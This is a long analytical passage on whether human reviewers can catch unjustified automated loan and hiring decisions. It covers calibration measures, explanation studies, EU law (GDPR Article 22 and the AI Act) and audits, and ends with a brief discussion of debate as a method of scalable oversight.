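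The argument fits the rejection email that gave "because you are a woman" as its reason. The norm against sex discrimination is widely known, and participants rated the decision as much less fair. The argument also fits the hospital experiment by Lima and colleagues, in which people judged a lawful use of race in treating kidney disease to be about as unfair as an unlawful use of gender. They were wrong about the use of race by the legal standard, but they may have known the medical rule and rejected it. To distinguish ignorance from disagreement, researchers would have to state the norm and ask people to apply it even if they disagree with it.

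The argument claims too much as a general account, because a missing norm is probably the main obstacle only when the reason is easy to understand and the rule about it is specialised, as with caring duties in the Austrian system. Participants who missed the women's colleges lacked a fact rather than a norm. A reader needs both to see the problem with the postcode penalty, since "postcode −15" will still look harmless if she is told only that lenders may not discriminate by ethnicity. A norm also would not let her verify a prediction about repayment, which was the obstacle that Fok and Weld identified.

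### When familiarity misleads

If lay users miss unjustified decisions because they don't know the subject, people who know it well should spot more of them, but familiarity also brings prejudices. Many people have firm ideas about which defendants are dangerous, but are unlikely to have prejudices about spruce trees.

Chen, Liao and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe how people weigh an AI's output against their own intuition when deciding whether to override it. People can't easily tell whether that intuition comes from real knowledge of the field. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, found that explanations changed people's beliefs about which information mattered, but unevenly. The researchers interpret this unevenness as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing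 beliefs. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, warn that interactive explanations may reinforce human biases.

Prejudice can look like poor sensitivity in the data. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1 and no general bias, so she marks 69% of unjustified refusals and 31% of justified ones as unjustified. Suppose she is also prejudiced against people from the penalised postcodes, and needs evidence half a standard deviation stronger before she marks their refusals as unjustified. If all the unjustified refusals come from those postcodes and all the justified ones from elsewhere, her hit rate falls to 50% while her false alarm rate stays at 31%. Her measured d′ is then only 0.5, although her ability to tell the two kinds of refusal apart has not changed.

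A study that included justified and unjustified refusals from both areas would find that the user had a d′ of 1 in each area but a higher threshold in the penalised one. She would need different help from someone who lacked knowledge of the field, because more information about the area might only strengthen her opinion of it. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat experience alone as a qualification, but it doesn't count against telling people what the norm is.

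### Strangers in place of applicants

Most participants in these experiments are paid strangers, who know less about the case than the applicant does and have less at stake. These differences don't all bias a study in the same direction.

| How a paid participant differs from the applicant | Likely bias in the study |
|---|---|
| Doesn't know the applicant's real history | Too few hits on false data |
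| Doesn't live in the penalised area | Too few hits on the postcode penalty |
| Loses nothing by accepting a bad refusal | Too few hits, because checking isn't worth the effort |
| Doesn't want the loan | Too few false alarms |
| Sees many applicants' files | Too many hits on faults that appear as patterns |
| Has instructions to judge whether the decision is justified | Too many hits and too many false alarms |
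| Has more education than many applicants | Probably too many hits |

The bias is clearest for false data, which an applicant can recognise from memory. A low hit rate among strangers is therefore almost no evidence of how well applicants would do.

People overrelied less in the maze experiments when they earned more for a correct answer, so an applicant with a home at stake should check a decision more carefully than an online worker. But she also wants a particular answer, and will often object to a refusal that was justified. Paying participants for accuracy reproduces her effort but not her preference for approval.

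It is unclear whether studies overstate or understate applicants' ability to spot the postcode penalty. The applicant knows her neighbours, but a participant who reads 40 files may notice that people from across the road keep getting better scores. Education probably makes participants look more capable than applicants as a whole, since 77% of Mehrotra and colleagues' lay users and 22 of the 30 people in Schmude and colleagues' study had degrees.

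Researchers could reduce several of these biases at once by having each participant learn an invented life history, showing her one refusal based on a file that may contain errors, and paying her if she gets it reversed. She would know her own case, see nobody else's and want to win. She still wouldn't have lived in the area for 20 years, so real applicants would probably remain better at recognising what a postcode stands for.

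Paid online participants are also imperfect substitutes for reviewers. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a 2026 working paper on small-business lending, finds that loan officers add more to an AI's recommendations when they use more soft information, meaning what they know about a borrower beyond the figures. Online participants have only the figures. In a field experiment described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. Loan officers have knowledge to draw on when they do this. Lay users don't, so the same encouragement might only make them object more often.

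## What confidence ratings add

Two people who object to the same refusal may differ greatly in how sure they are. One may know that most people in the postcode that counted against the applicant belong to an ethnic minority, while the other finds the refusal a bit harsh. The verdict alone doesn't show this difference. Many studies therefore follow each verdict with the question "How sure are you?"

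Confidence ratings can suggest which correct verdicts were lucky guesses, and whether an aid makes people more certain without making them right more often. Researchers can also use them to show how hits and false alarms would change if people objected less readily, by counting only the objections made above a chosen level of confidence. A bank with a thousand appeals and two loan officers could use the ratings to decide which appeals to read first.

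### Confidence in what?

Confidence in one's own verdict is easy to confuse with trust in the system and with the system's stated confidence. An applicant may generally trust the bank's computer and read that it is 92% sure she would default, yet still be 95% sure that her refusal is unjustified because the missed payments in her file aren't hers. The system's figure is only about repayment, so even if the postcode penalty raised it to 92%, it doesn't show that the penalty is unfair.

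Trust in an assistant doesn't reliably predict how much people rely on it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes earlier research in which people who considered themselves very familiar with a task trusted an assistant more but relied on it less.

In this field, "calibration" usually means the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, which researchers can check. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, instead measured "trust calibration" by asking 342 people in South Korea to rate how well their trust in an AI system they had used matched its performance. People who trusted their system more also reported better calibration. As Rehman points out, the survey didn't measure how well any of the systems performed. Someone who fully trusted a system that performed badly could therefore have reported excellent calibration.

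### Two people who are right equally often

Suppose Ana and Ben each object to 100 refusals, and each is right about 70 of them. Ana's confidence averages 85% when she is right and 84% when she is wrong. Ben's averages 80% when he is right and 55% when he is wrong.

Ben is better calibrated than Ana. Both are right in 70% of their objections, but his average confidence is 72.5%, while hers is almost 85%. He also has better resolution, which means that he is more confident when he is right than when he is wrong, whereas Ana's confidence hardly changes. If she said 70% every time, she would be perfectly calibrated on average, but her ratings would not help separate her correct objections from her incorrect ones.

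To see what this means for a loan officer, suppose they both use only two ratings, 100% for "certain" and 50% for "guessing". The averages above then imply roughly these results:

| Rating | Ana's objections | Ben's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Certain (100%) | 69, of which 49 are right | 45, of which 42 are right |
| Guessing (50%) | 31, of which 21 are right | 55, of which 28 are right |

An officer with time to read 45 objections would find 42 good ones if she read those Ben is certain about. If she read 45 that Ana is certain about, she would find about 32, hardly more than if she picked at random.

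### How many verdicts the measures need

Expected calibration error sorts verdicts into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that were right:

Calibration error = sum over bands of (share of verdicts in band) × |average confidence − share right|

Ben's error is about 3.5 percentage points and Ana's is about 26. Ana's error is larger than her overall overconfidence of 15 points because the measure ignores direction, so her underconfidence when she feels she is guessing adds to her overconfidence when she feels certain instead of offsetting it.

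This measure needs many verdicts in every band. If a perfectly calibrated person gives 40 verdicts spread evenly over five bands, chance alone will typically produce an error of about 12 points. With 400 verdicts, the error will typically be about 4 points.

The usual measure of resolution is the area under the type 2 curve, or AUC. "Type 2" refers to judgements about one's own verdicts. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no resolution and 1 means perfect resolution. Ana's AUC is 0.51 and Ben's is 0.75. Someone with no resolution who gets 14 of 20 verdicts right could easily score between 0.22 and 0.78 by luck. With 200 verdicts, the range narrows to about 0.41 to 0.59.

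The AUC also depends on how good people are at the task. Under the simplest signal detection model, an unbiased person who used all her evidence when rating her confidence would have an AUC of about 0.64 if her d′ were 0.84, and 0.76 if it were 1.68. (A mixture of very easy and very hard cases can raise the AUC above these values, as it might for Ben.) An aid that improved people's verdicts could therefore raise their AUC even if they were no better at judging their own verdicts.

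Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person would need to produce her pattern of confidence ratings if she used all her evidence when giving them. If her meta-d′ equals her actual d′, she is using all of it, and if it is half her actual d′, she is losing a good deal. The calculation sorts her hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances by level of confidence. With four levels, that makes 16 counts, so 40 verdicts would leave an average of 2.5 in each. An average of ten would take 160 verdicts, and some counts would still be close to zero. Few people will read 160 loan files carefully, so a study of realistic decisions will usually have to estimate meta-d′ for a whole group.

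### Feeling sure without being right

People often feel they understand something, such as how a bicycle works, until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for this illusion in people without a technical background who were using explanations of loan predictions.

Their main online experiment had 107 participants, all with at least an undergraduate degree. Participants had up to five minutes to look at a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. They then rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. Next, they saw the same kind of table with SHAP values, in which red cells raised the estimated risk and blue cells lowered it, and rated their understanding again. They then wrote an explanation of how the model worked,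 answered eight test questions about its predictions, and saw their results.

People's average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 with the explanations and stayed near that level through the writing task and the test. It fell to 3.64 when they saw their results. They had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

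The experiment shows that people's sense of understanding is fragile. It can't show whether the explanations raised that sense without improving real understanding, because nobody took a test before seeing them. The test was also rather demanding. The instructions described level 4 as understanding the relative importance of the features, but six of the eight questions asked for the model's risk estimate to within a band of 20 percentage points. Someone could honestly choose level 4 and fail most of them. Still, 72 of the 107 people lowered their rating after seeing their results, evidently because they thought it had been too generous.

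Explaining the model seemed to lower people's ratings only when a moderator was present. In a similar study with a moderator, 19 of 40 people lowered their rating after writing their explanation. Online, without a moderator, 27 of 107 did, and the average drop wasn't significant.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separated confidence from accuracy more cleanly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across their two main experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a language model's answers and rated how likely each answer was to be right. The ratings therefore measure trust in a particular answer rather than participants' confidence in their own verdicts.

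With the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC of people's ratings was about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. For one model, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest versions, and the data were about four times more likely if length had no effect on AUC than if it had one. The models in this study are old,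 but the result is about readers, so newer models may well have the same effect, and a bank could make its written rationale more convincing by adding a paragraph.

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers included "I am not sure", raised the AUC to between 0.65 and 0.69. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ratings in which the wording happened to match. People's own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the right one. Recognising a doubtful case could still be useful to someone reviewing refusals, since she can pass it to somebody who knows more.

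In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, people solved 12.98 but believed they had solved 16.50. Their confidence in their answers averaged 82% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong, which makes them more like Ana than Ben.

The second study gives little support for blaming the AI for this. Its 452 participants could earn a bonus for accurately estimating their scores.

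| Group | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so people using it were overconfident, but no more than people working alone. In the first study, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

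Fernandes and colleagues also report that 36 of the 246 people had an AUC of 0.5 or less, and treat these people's confidence as random or worse. But each person answered only 20 problems, so even if everyone's true AUC had been the study's average of 0.62, chance alone would have put roughly that many people below 0.5.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites evidence that learners overestimate their understanding when they practise with help that they won't have in the test. An applicant who has spent ten minutes with a what-if tool may likewise feel ready to argue her case but struggle to do so without the tool.

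### Sorting appeals and weighting votes

One could argue that imperfect confidence ratings are still useful. An AUC of 0.62 is better than chance, so a bank could use the ratings to flag likely guesses or to give more weight to the most confident of several reviewers.

Confidence ratings help, but the gain is small. If someone's objections are right 70% of the time, and she marks about half of them as "sure" with an AUC of 0.62 for telling right objections from wrong ones, about 79% of her "sure" objections will be right, compared with 59% of the others. That difference is useful when officers can't read every objection. But the ratings don't identify guesses very well, and a bank that threw out the less confident objections would discard many good ones.

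Suppose three reviewers vote, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A simple majority is then right 78% of the time. The alternative is to follow the reviewers who are sure, and count the others only to break a tie or when nobody is sure.

| Three reviewers like | Simple majority | Sure votes first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (AUC 0.51) | 78% | 77% |
| The person with an AUC of 0.62 | 78% | 80% |
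| Ben (AUC 0.75) | 78% | 87% |

Weighting votes by confidence would be very useful with three reviewers like Ben, but the average participant in these studies scored much closer to 0.62. The calculation also overstates the benefit because reviewers who read the same explanation won't make independent mistakes. When Steyvers and colleagues compared participants' average ratings for nine styles of explanation, the correlation between two people was typically 0.55 in two of the groups and 0.34 in the third. A long, confidently worded explanation for a bad refusal would probably make all three reviewers more confident, and weighting their votes by confidence could then make the result worse.

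These AUC values come from exam, trivia and logic questions, and resolution may be quite different when people try to spot unjustified decisions. Someone who recognises her neighbour's missed payments in her file has an excellent reason to be sure, but someone prejudiced against the penalised postcodes may feel just as sure that the refusals there are justified. A bank that wanted to sort appeals by confidence should first test this method on cases with a known answer.

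### Average ratings from small groups

People use confidence scales differently. One person writes 90% to mean "fairly sure", while another never goes above 70%. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, the standard deviation of people's average confidence was about 14 points for right answers and nearly 17 for wrong ones. Some of this variation reflects real differences in how sure people felt, but if a study reports only averages, readers can't separate those differences from habits in using the scale.

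With a standard deviation of 15 points and 12 people per group, the averages of two groups could differ by 12 points by chance even if the aid had no effect. One participant who switched from 55% to 95% would raise her group's average by more than 3 points. The same problem affects Chromik and colleagues' ratings on a seven-point scale, which had a standard deviation of about 1.3. Two separate groups of 12 could differ by one point through chance alone, more than twice the rise that followed the explanations.

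People use confidence scales differently. Chromik and colleagues avoided much of this problem by asking the same people repeatedly and giving examples of what levels 1, 4 and 7 meant. Comparing each person's ratings with her own earlier ones removes the effect of any consistent tendency to rate high or low, but someone who starts at 95% has little room to go up. Researchers can also compare each person's confidence when she is right with her confidence when she is wrong, which is closer to what a loan officer needs to know. Average confidence alone doesn't show this difference, and it can make a reviewer look better just because she gives higher ratings.

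## What the studies show about human oversight

Banks that let a computer score applicants usually promise that a person checks the results. The promise is worth something to an applicant only if that person can do the job, and the argument for relying on her has at least five premises:

1. She sees the information that bears on whether a decision is justified.
2. She can tell justified decisions from unjustified ones.
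3. She acts on her judgement when it differs from the system's.
4. She has the power to change the outcome.
5. She can keep pace with the system.

All five premises have to hold for the same decision, so moderate weaknesses in several of them can seriously weaken the check. If each premise holds for 80% of the unjustified refusals, and the failures are independent, the check corrects only about 33% of those refusals (0.8 to the fifth power). An explanation aid can improve a clerk's information and perhaps the clerk's judgement, but it can't provide more time or authority.

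### What the law asks of the human check

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but people who have consented can still state their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

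The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a bank could have a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal and then claim that a person had decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. A bank that nearly always follows a score it buys from an agency therefore gains little by having a clerk confirm each refusal.

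In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in CK's position can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as the data-protection blog datenschutz notizen quotes the judgment. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company need not hand over its algorithm, but it can't withhold information just by claiming business secrecy. An authority or court must see the disputed information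 and weigh both sides' interests.

The words "actually applied" would help the applicant with 25 points. If the postcode decided her case, the bank couldn't meet this standard by citing her three years in the job, even if that was true. Zhou and Joachims showed how easily an organisation can find a true reason that didn't decide the case. But the Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. "With an income of 39 you would have got the loan" seems to do that, and it leaves out the postcode. A court would have to decide whether one such sentence enables anyone to challenge the refusal.

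The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring systems and systems that screen job applicants as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

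These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the main ones (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to the trade federation Leaseurope. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists credit scoring and employment screening among the stand-alone systems, so as of October 2026 no bank has to meet Article 14 yet.

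The date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the duties on providers, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. If the classification rules don't apply before December 2027, the right to an explanation would have little practical effect until then. Article 22 and the ruling in CK's case already apply, regardless of what happens to the AI Act.

Lawmakers elsewhere also rely on human review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that keeping a person in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, and thinks the assumption behind it deserves much closer scrutiny.

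### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, because they are bad at judging the quality of algorithmic advice and at correcting it. Second, the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can buy a doubtful algorithm, point to the official who signs off on each case, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

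The reassurance seems to work on the people affected, too. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 223 participants a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals, either with a fully automated system or with a person and an AI together. Participants thought the combination more able and more benevolent, and people who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker also tended to think the process fairer. Nothing in the scenario showed that the person caught any mistakes. (The same group's earlier loan study found no such benefit from oversight, so the effect may depend on the setting or on what the person's role is.)

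Green proposes putting the burden on institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that case democratically before the agency could adopt the system.

Green's argument is persuasive about who should bear the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that human checks are useless. Loan officers who know things about a borrower that the data leave out seem to add something to an AI's advice, so a policy could reasonably keep them and drop reviewers who see only what is on the screen. The evidence Green demands would distinguish these two kinds of reviewer. To collect it, a bank could mix refusals with known faults into its reviewers' ordinary work, then count how many they catch and how often they object to sound refusals. With about 80 planted cases, it could estimate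 a catch rate of 70% to within ten percentage points either way.

### Professionals who knew that the system discriminated

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Their job is to choose among applicants, so one might expect them to do better than the lay users in most of the experiments described so far.

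The applicants were 528 members of the public who, earlier that year, had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They had also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 points, saw it grow to 300 and decided how much to give back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and picked one from each pair. Professionals in human resources earned more if the applicant they picked had solved more sums, and those in banking earned more if the applicant had repaid more.

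About a third of the professionals (460) chose without AI advice. Another 477 had advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The remaining 474 had advice from a "fair" AI, which left out both features. Everyone with an AI saw a table of the characteristics it favoured and how strongly, with plus and minus signs beside each applicant's characteristics. The researchers also told people which kind of AI they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

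In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues point out that oversight can fail because people follow a discriminatory system or because they overrule a fair one to suit their own prejudices.

People didn't follow either system much. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps above the other's, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, while choosing at random would give 50%. The fair AI's grades had no more influence than the generic AI's. The table shows how the chosen applicants performed and how the recommended applicants would have performed.

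| Advice | Sums solved: applicant chosen | Sums solved: applicant recommended | Points repaid: applicant chosen | Points repaid: applicant recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | – | 109.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

The professionals did no better than chance without an AI, and advice from one didn't help them. The last column probably overstates how well the systems did, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 applicants whom the professionals later chose between and didn't keep back a separate group for a final test.

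The advice was weak, but it still affected who was chosen. People working alone slightly favoured women, and this preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, fewer Italians were chosen. The effect on women is less clear because the accounts differ. The report's summary and the conference paper describe a new bias against women under the generic AI, while the detailed results describe a smaller gap between the sexes under both systems, and a reversal mainly among male professionals. The generic AI evidently shifted choices towards men, but by an uncertain amount.

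The two groups gave nearly the same answer when asked afterwards how fair their AI had been. On a four-point scale, the fair AI scored 0.14 points higher in hiring and 0.03 points higher in lending, and neither difference was significant. This failure is striking because the table showed participants the forbidden features and the instructions explained what they meant.

Differences in what the two groups saw and had at stake help explain why the lay participants in the experiment by Lima and colleagues objected so strongly to the email that said "because you are a woman". They read one sentence about one applicant, whereas the professionals saw gender as one row among six and had money at stake in sums and repayments. Some of the professionals also may not have accepted the norm against choosing by gender. Before choosing, only 17% rated gender irrelevant to the choice. When the researchers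 asked whether it was all right in this survey to choose by gender, the average answer was closest to "no, rarely", although "no, never" was also an option. Someone who thinks choosing by gender is occasionally acceptable can understand "gender: high importance" and still see nothing to report.

The experiment did not measure how well participants could catch individual bad recommendations. It had no answer key marking each recommendation as justified or unjustified, so hits and false alarms can't be counted. Both AI groups saw explanations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanations. Knowing how to hire people is also little help in predicting who is quick at arithmetic.

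A 2025 experiment at the University of Washington points to greater obedience. Participants received advice from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race, then picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices reflected the AI's bias. They had no other basis for choosing among the four equal candidates and lost nothing by following the AI, so it isn't surprising that the advice influenced them more than it did professionals who had six characteristics and their own opinions to consider. Reviewers are poor protection against a system's mistakes if they mostly ignore it or mostly copy it.

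### Willingness, authority and time

The Joint Research Centre also interviewed 13 of its professionals. They saw themselves as representatives of their employer, weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. So a reviewer may notice the postcode penalty, disapprove of it and still approve the refusal, because she takes the penalty to be bank policy. In the earlier terms, her sensitivity is fine but her threshold for objecting is very high. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions turned out well, which reviewers need in order to learn which of their objections were sound.

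The reviewer's authority to override the system is the easiest premise to satisfy on paper. Article 14 requires that someone be able to disregard the output, and a bank can meet that requirement by providing an override button. But the reviewer may not be free to use it in practice. If each override needs a written reason and a manager's signature, while each confirmation needs one click, the bank is in effect discouraging overrides.

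Lack of time may be the most common problem. Green, a professor at the Ford School, told the *Financial Times* in February 2025 that human overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to get through (Ford School, 2025). A reviewer with 1,000 files and an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each, the same time Benk and Miller's participants spent on a 16-word puzzle when an AI simply gave them an answer. Participants who had tools for exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds, and at that pace the reviewer would finish fewer than 600 files. Loan files would probably take longer, since they are much more complicated than the puzzle.

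### Fifty bad decisions in a thousand

Unjustified refusals are presumably much rarer in practice than in the loan study imagined earlier, where they made up half of all refusals. The usual experiments therefore hide a difficulty that even a willing reviewer with enough time faces.

Suppose that 50 of the bank's 1,000 refusals are unjustified, and that reviewers who see the feature weights object to 70% of the unjustified refusals and 38% of the justified ones, as before. They catch 35 of the 50, but they also object to 361 of the 950 justified refusals, so only 9% of their 396 objections are correct. In the experiment, the same people with the same weights were right in 65% of their objections. The difference comes entirely from how rare unjustified refusals are at the bank.

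| Reviewers | Unjustified refusals caught, of 50 | Justified refusals challenged, of 950 | Share of objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the weights | 25 | 190 | 12% |
| With the weights | 35 | 361 | 9% |
| With the weights, but much slower to object | 10 | 48 | 17% |
| With an aid that improved discernment | 35 | 190 | 16% |

In the third row, sensitivity is the same but the threshold is higher, so people object to only 5% of the justified refusals. Their objections are more reliable, but they miss 40 of the 50 unjustified refusals. Real reviewers may well raise their threshold when faults are rare, because someone who learns that nine of her last ten objections were mistaken has good reason to object less.

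To catch 35 unjustified refusals and be right in half of their objections, the reviewers could challenge only 35 justified refusals. That would require a d′ of about 2.3, nearly three times their current d′. None of the explanation aids described so far has produced an improvement close to that size.

The objections can still be useful. Compared with showing no weights, showing them produces 10 more correct objections and 171 more mistaken ones, or about 17 mistaken ones for each additional wrongful refusal caught. If rechecking an objection takes ten minutes, the bank spends about three hours on each additional refusal it corrects, which many people would consider a reasonable use of time. But the second reviewer needs better evidence than the first had. With the same weights and skill, even a second reviewer who judged independently would confirm about 25 of the 35 correct objections and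 137 of the 361 mistaken ones, so about 85% of the objections she confirmed would be wrong. A reviewer who phoned the applicant and checked the payment records would do far better.

### What no single file shows

The reviewer can object to "postcode −15" when she sees it, but she cannot see a disparity between groups by looking at a single decision, because a refusal rate is calculated over a set of decisions.

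Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants live in the penalised postcodes. As in the earlier example, the minority makes up 80% of applicants there and 10% elsewhere, so 240 applicants belong to it. Suppose also that the bank would refuse 20% of each group without the penalty, and that the penalty turns 40 approvals into refusals, 32 of them for minority applicants. The bank then refuses 80 of the 240 minority applicants (33%) and 160 of the 760 others (21%).

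A clerk who reads 40 of these applications, chosen at random, will see about ten from the minority, three of them refused, and 30 from other applicants, six of them refused. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. If she reads only refusals, as most reviewers do, she can't work out either group's refusal rate, because she never sees who was approved. The files also may not record ethnicity. If the 12-point difference had come from small, sensible-looking deductions spread over ten features, every refusal could pass an honest and competent review.

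An audit examines all the decisions together. The bank approves 67% of minority applicants and 79% of the others. Across all 1,000 applicants, this 12-point gap is about 3.6 times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. But the ratio of the two rates is 0.84, which passes the American four-fifths benchmark that the AI in the study by Goyal and colleagues failed. An auditor who relied only on this benchmark would clear a system that had wrongly refused 40 people. If she can run the model herself, she can identify all 40 by rescoring every applicant without the postcode penalty. This test doesn't depend on a reviewer being suspicious or noticing anything.

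Auditors usually need to know who belongs to which group, but privacy law restricts the use of such data. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act help somewhat. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they extend the legal basis for certain processing of personal data to detect bias.

Audits have limits too. The gap in refusal rates doesn't prove that any particular refusal was unjustified. The same gap could arise without any forbidden reason if minority applicants had lower incomes and the norm lets the bank count income. An audit of the bank's records also can't reveal that two missed payments belong to another customer of the same name, because the records themselves are wrong, but the applicant can spot this in seconds. Audits and individual challenges therefore catch different faults, and a bank that offered only one would miss those caught by the other.

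In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre also draws on its own results to call for continuous monitoring of the decisions that people and AI make together, since testing the AI alone would miss what the people add. In its experiment, professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with the fair AI as without it, so this monitoring would have mattered even when the AI was fair.

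Some patterns can be found only when outsiders combine what they know. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 experts on AI regulation about a French system that predicts welfare fraud. It scores 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. A household can contest a flag it thinks is a mistake, but in October 2024 civil society organisations criticised the whole system as discriminatory and ineffective. The experts therefore distinguished individual from collective contestation. They also warned that neither explanations nor rights to contest are effective if the policy behind the system is flawed.

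### Judging a system that knows more than you do

The loan reviewer faces a problem similar to what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise systems that know more than they do about the subject. Much of that work uses lay judges and adds an opponent to argue against the system's answer, which ordinary explanation aids don't provide.

In a debate, two well-informed advocates argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this with human debaters, and Khan and colleagues (2024) with language models. Both studies used questions about a text that the debaters could quote but the judges couldn't read. Debate is naturally compared with a single adviser who argues for one answer, right or wrong. Each paper's title states its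 main result: *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

The bank's written rationale gives only one side's case for a fixed conclusion. If the applicant with 25 points had an advocate who could run the model, he would immediately point out that she would score 40 with an address across the road. The bank's side might answer that only 85% of past borrowers in her area repaid. The reviewer would then know that the dispute was about the postcode, without having had to suspect it herself. This is an advantage over the what-if tool and the interactive justification, which both depend on the user asking the right question.

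Other features of those experiments don't carry over to loans. A question about a story has an answer in the text, so a quotation can expose a debater's misreading, but nothing in a loan file settles whether the applicant will repay. Facts can settle whether the applicant's postcode changed the result. Whether a bank may consider postcodes is a matter of norms, and two advocates can disagree about it without either saying anything false. Where old records can support either decision, as they usually could in the simulation by Zhou and Joachims, a debate might consist of two accurate and equally selective speeches.

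In the usual debate set-up, every judge also chooses between one right answer and one wrong one. At the bank, an advocate would attack all 1,000 refusals, although 950 of them are justified. If debate made reviewers extremely good, with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate (a d′ of about 2.6), they would make 45 correct objections and 95 mistaken ones. That is far better than 35 correct objections among 396, but about two-thirds of the objections would still be wrong, and each of the 1,000 files would have needed a debate.

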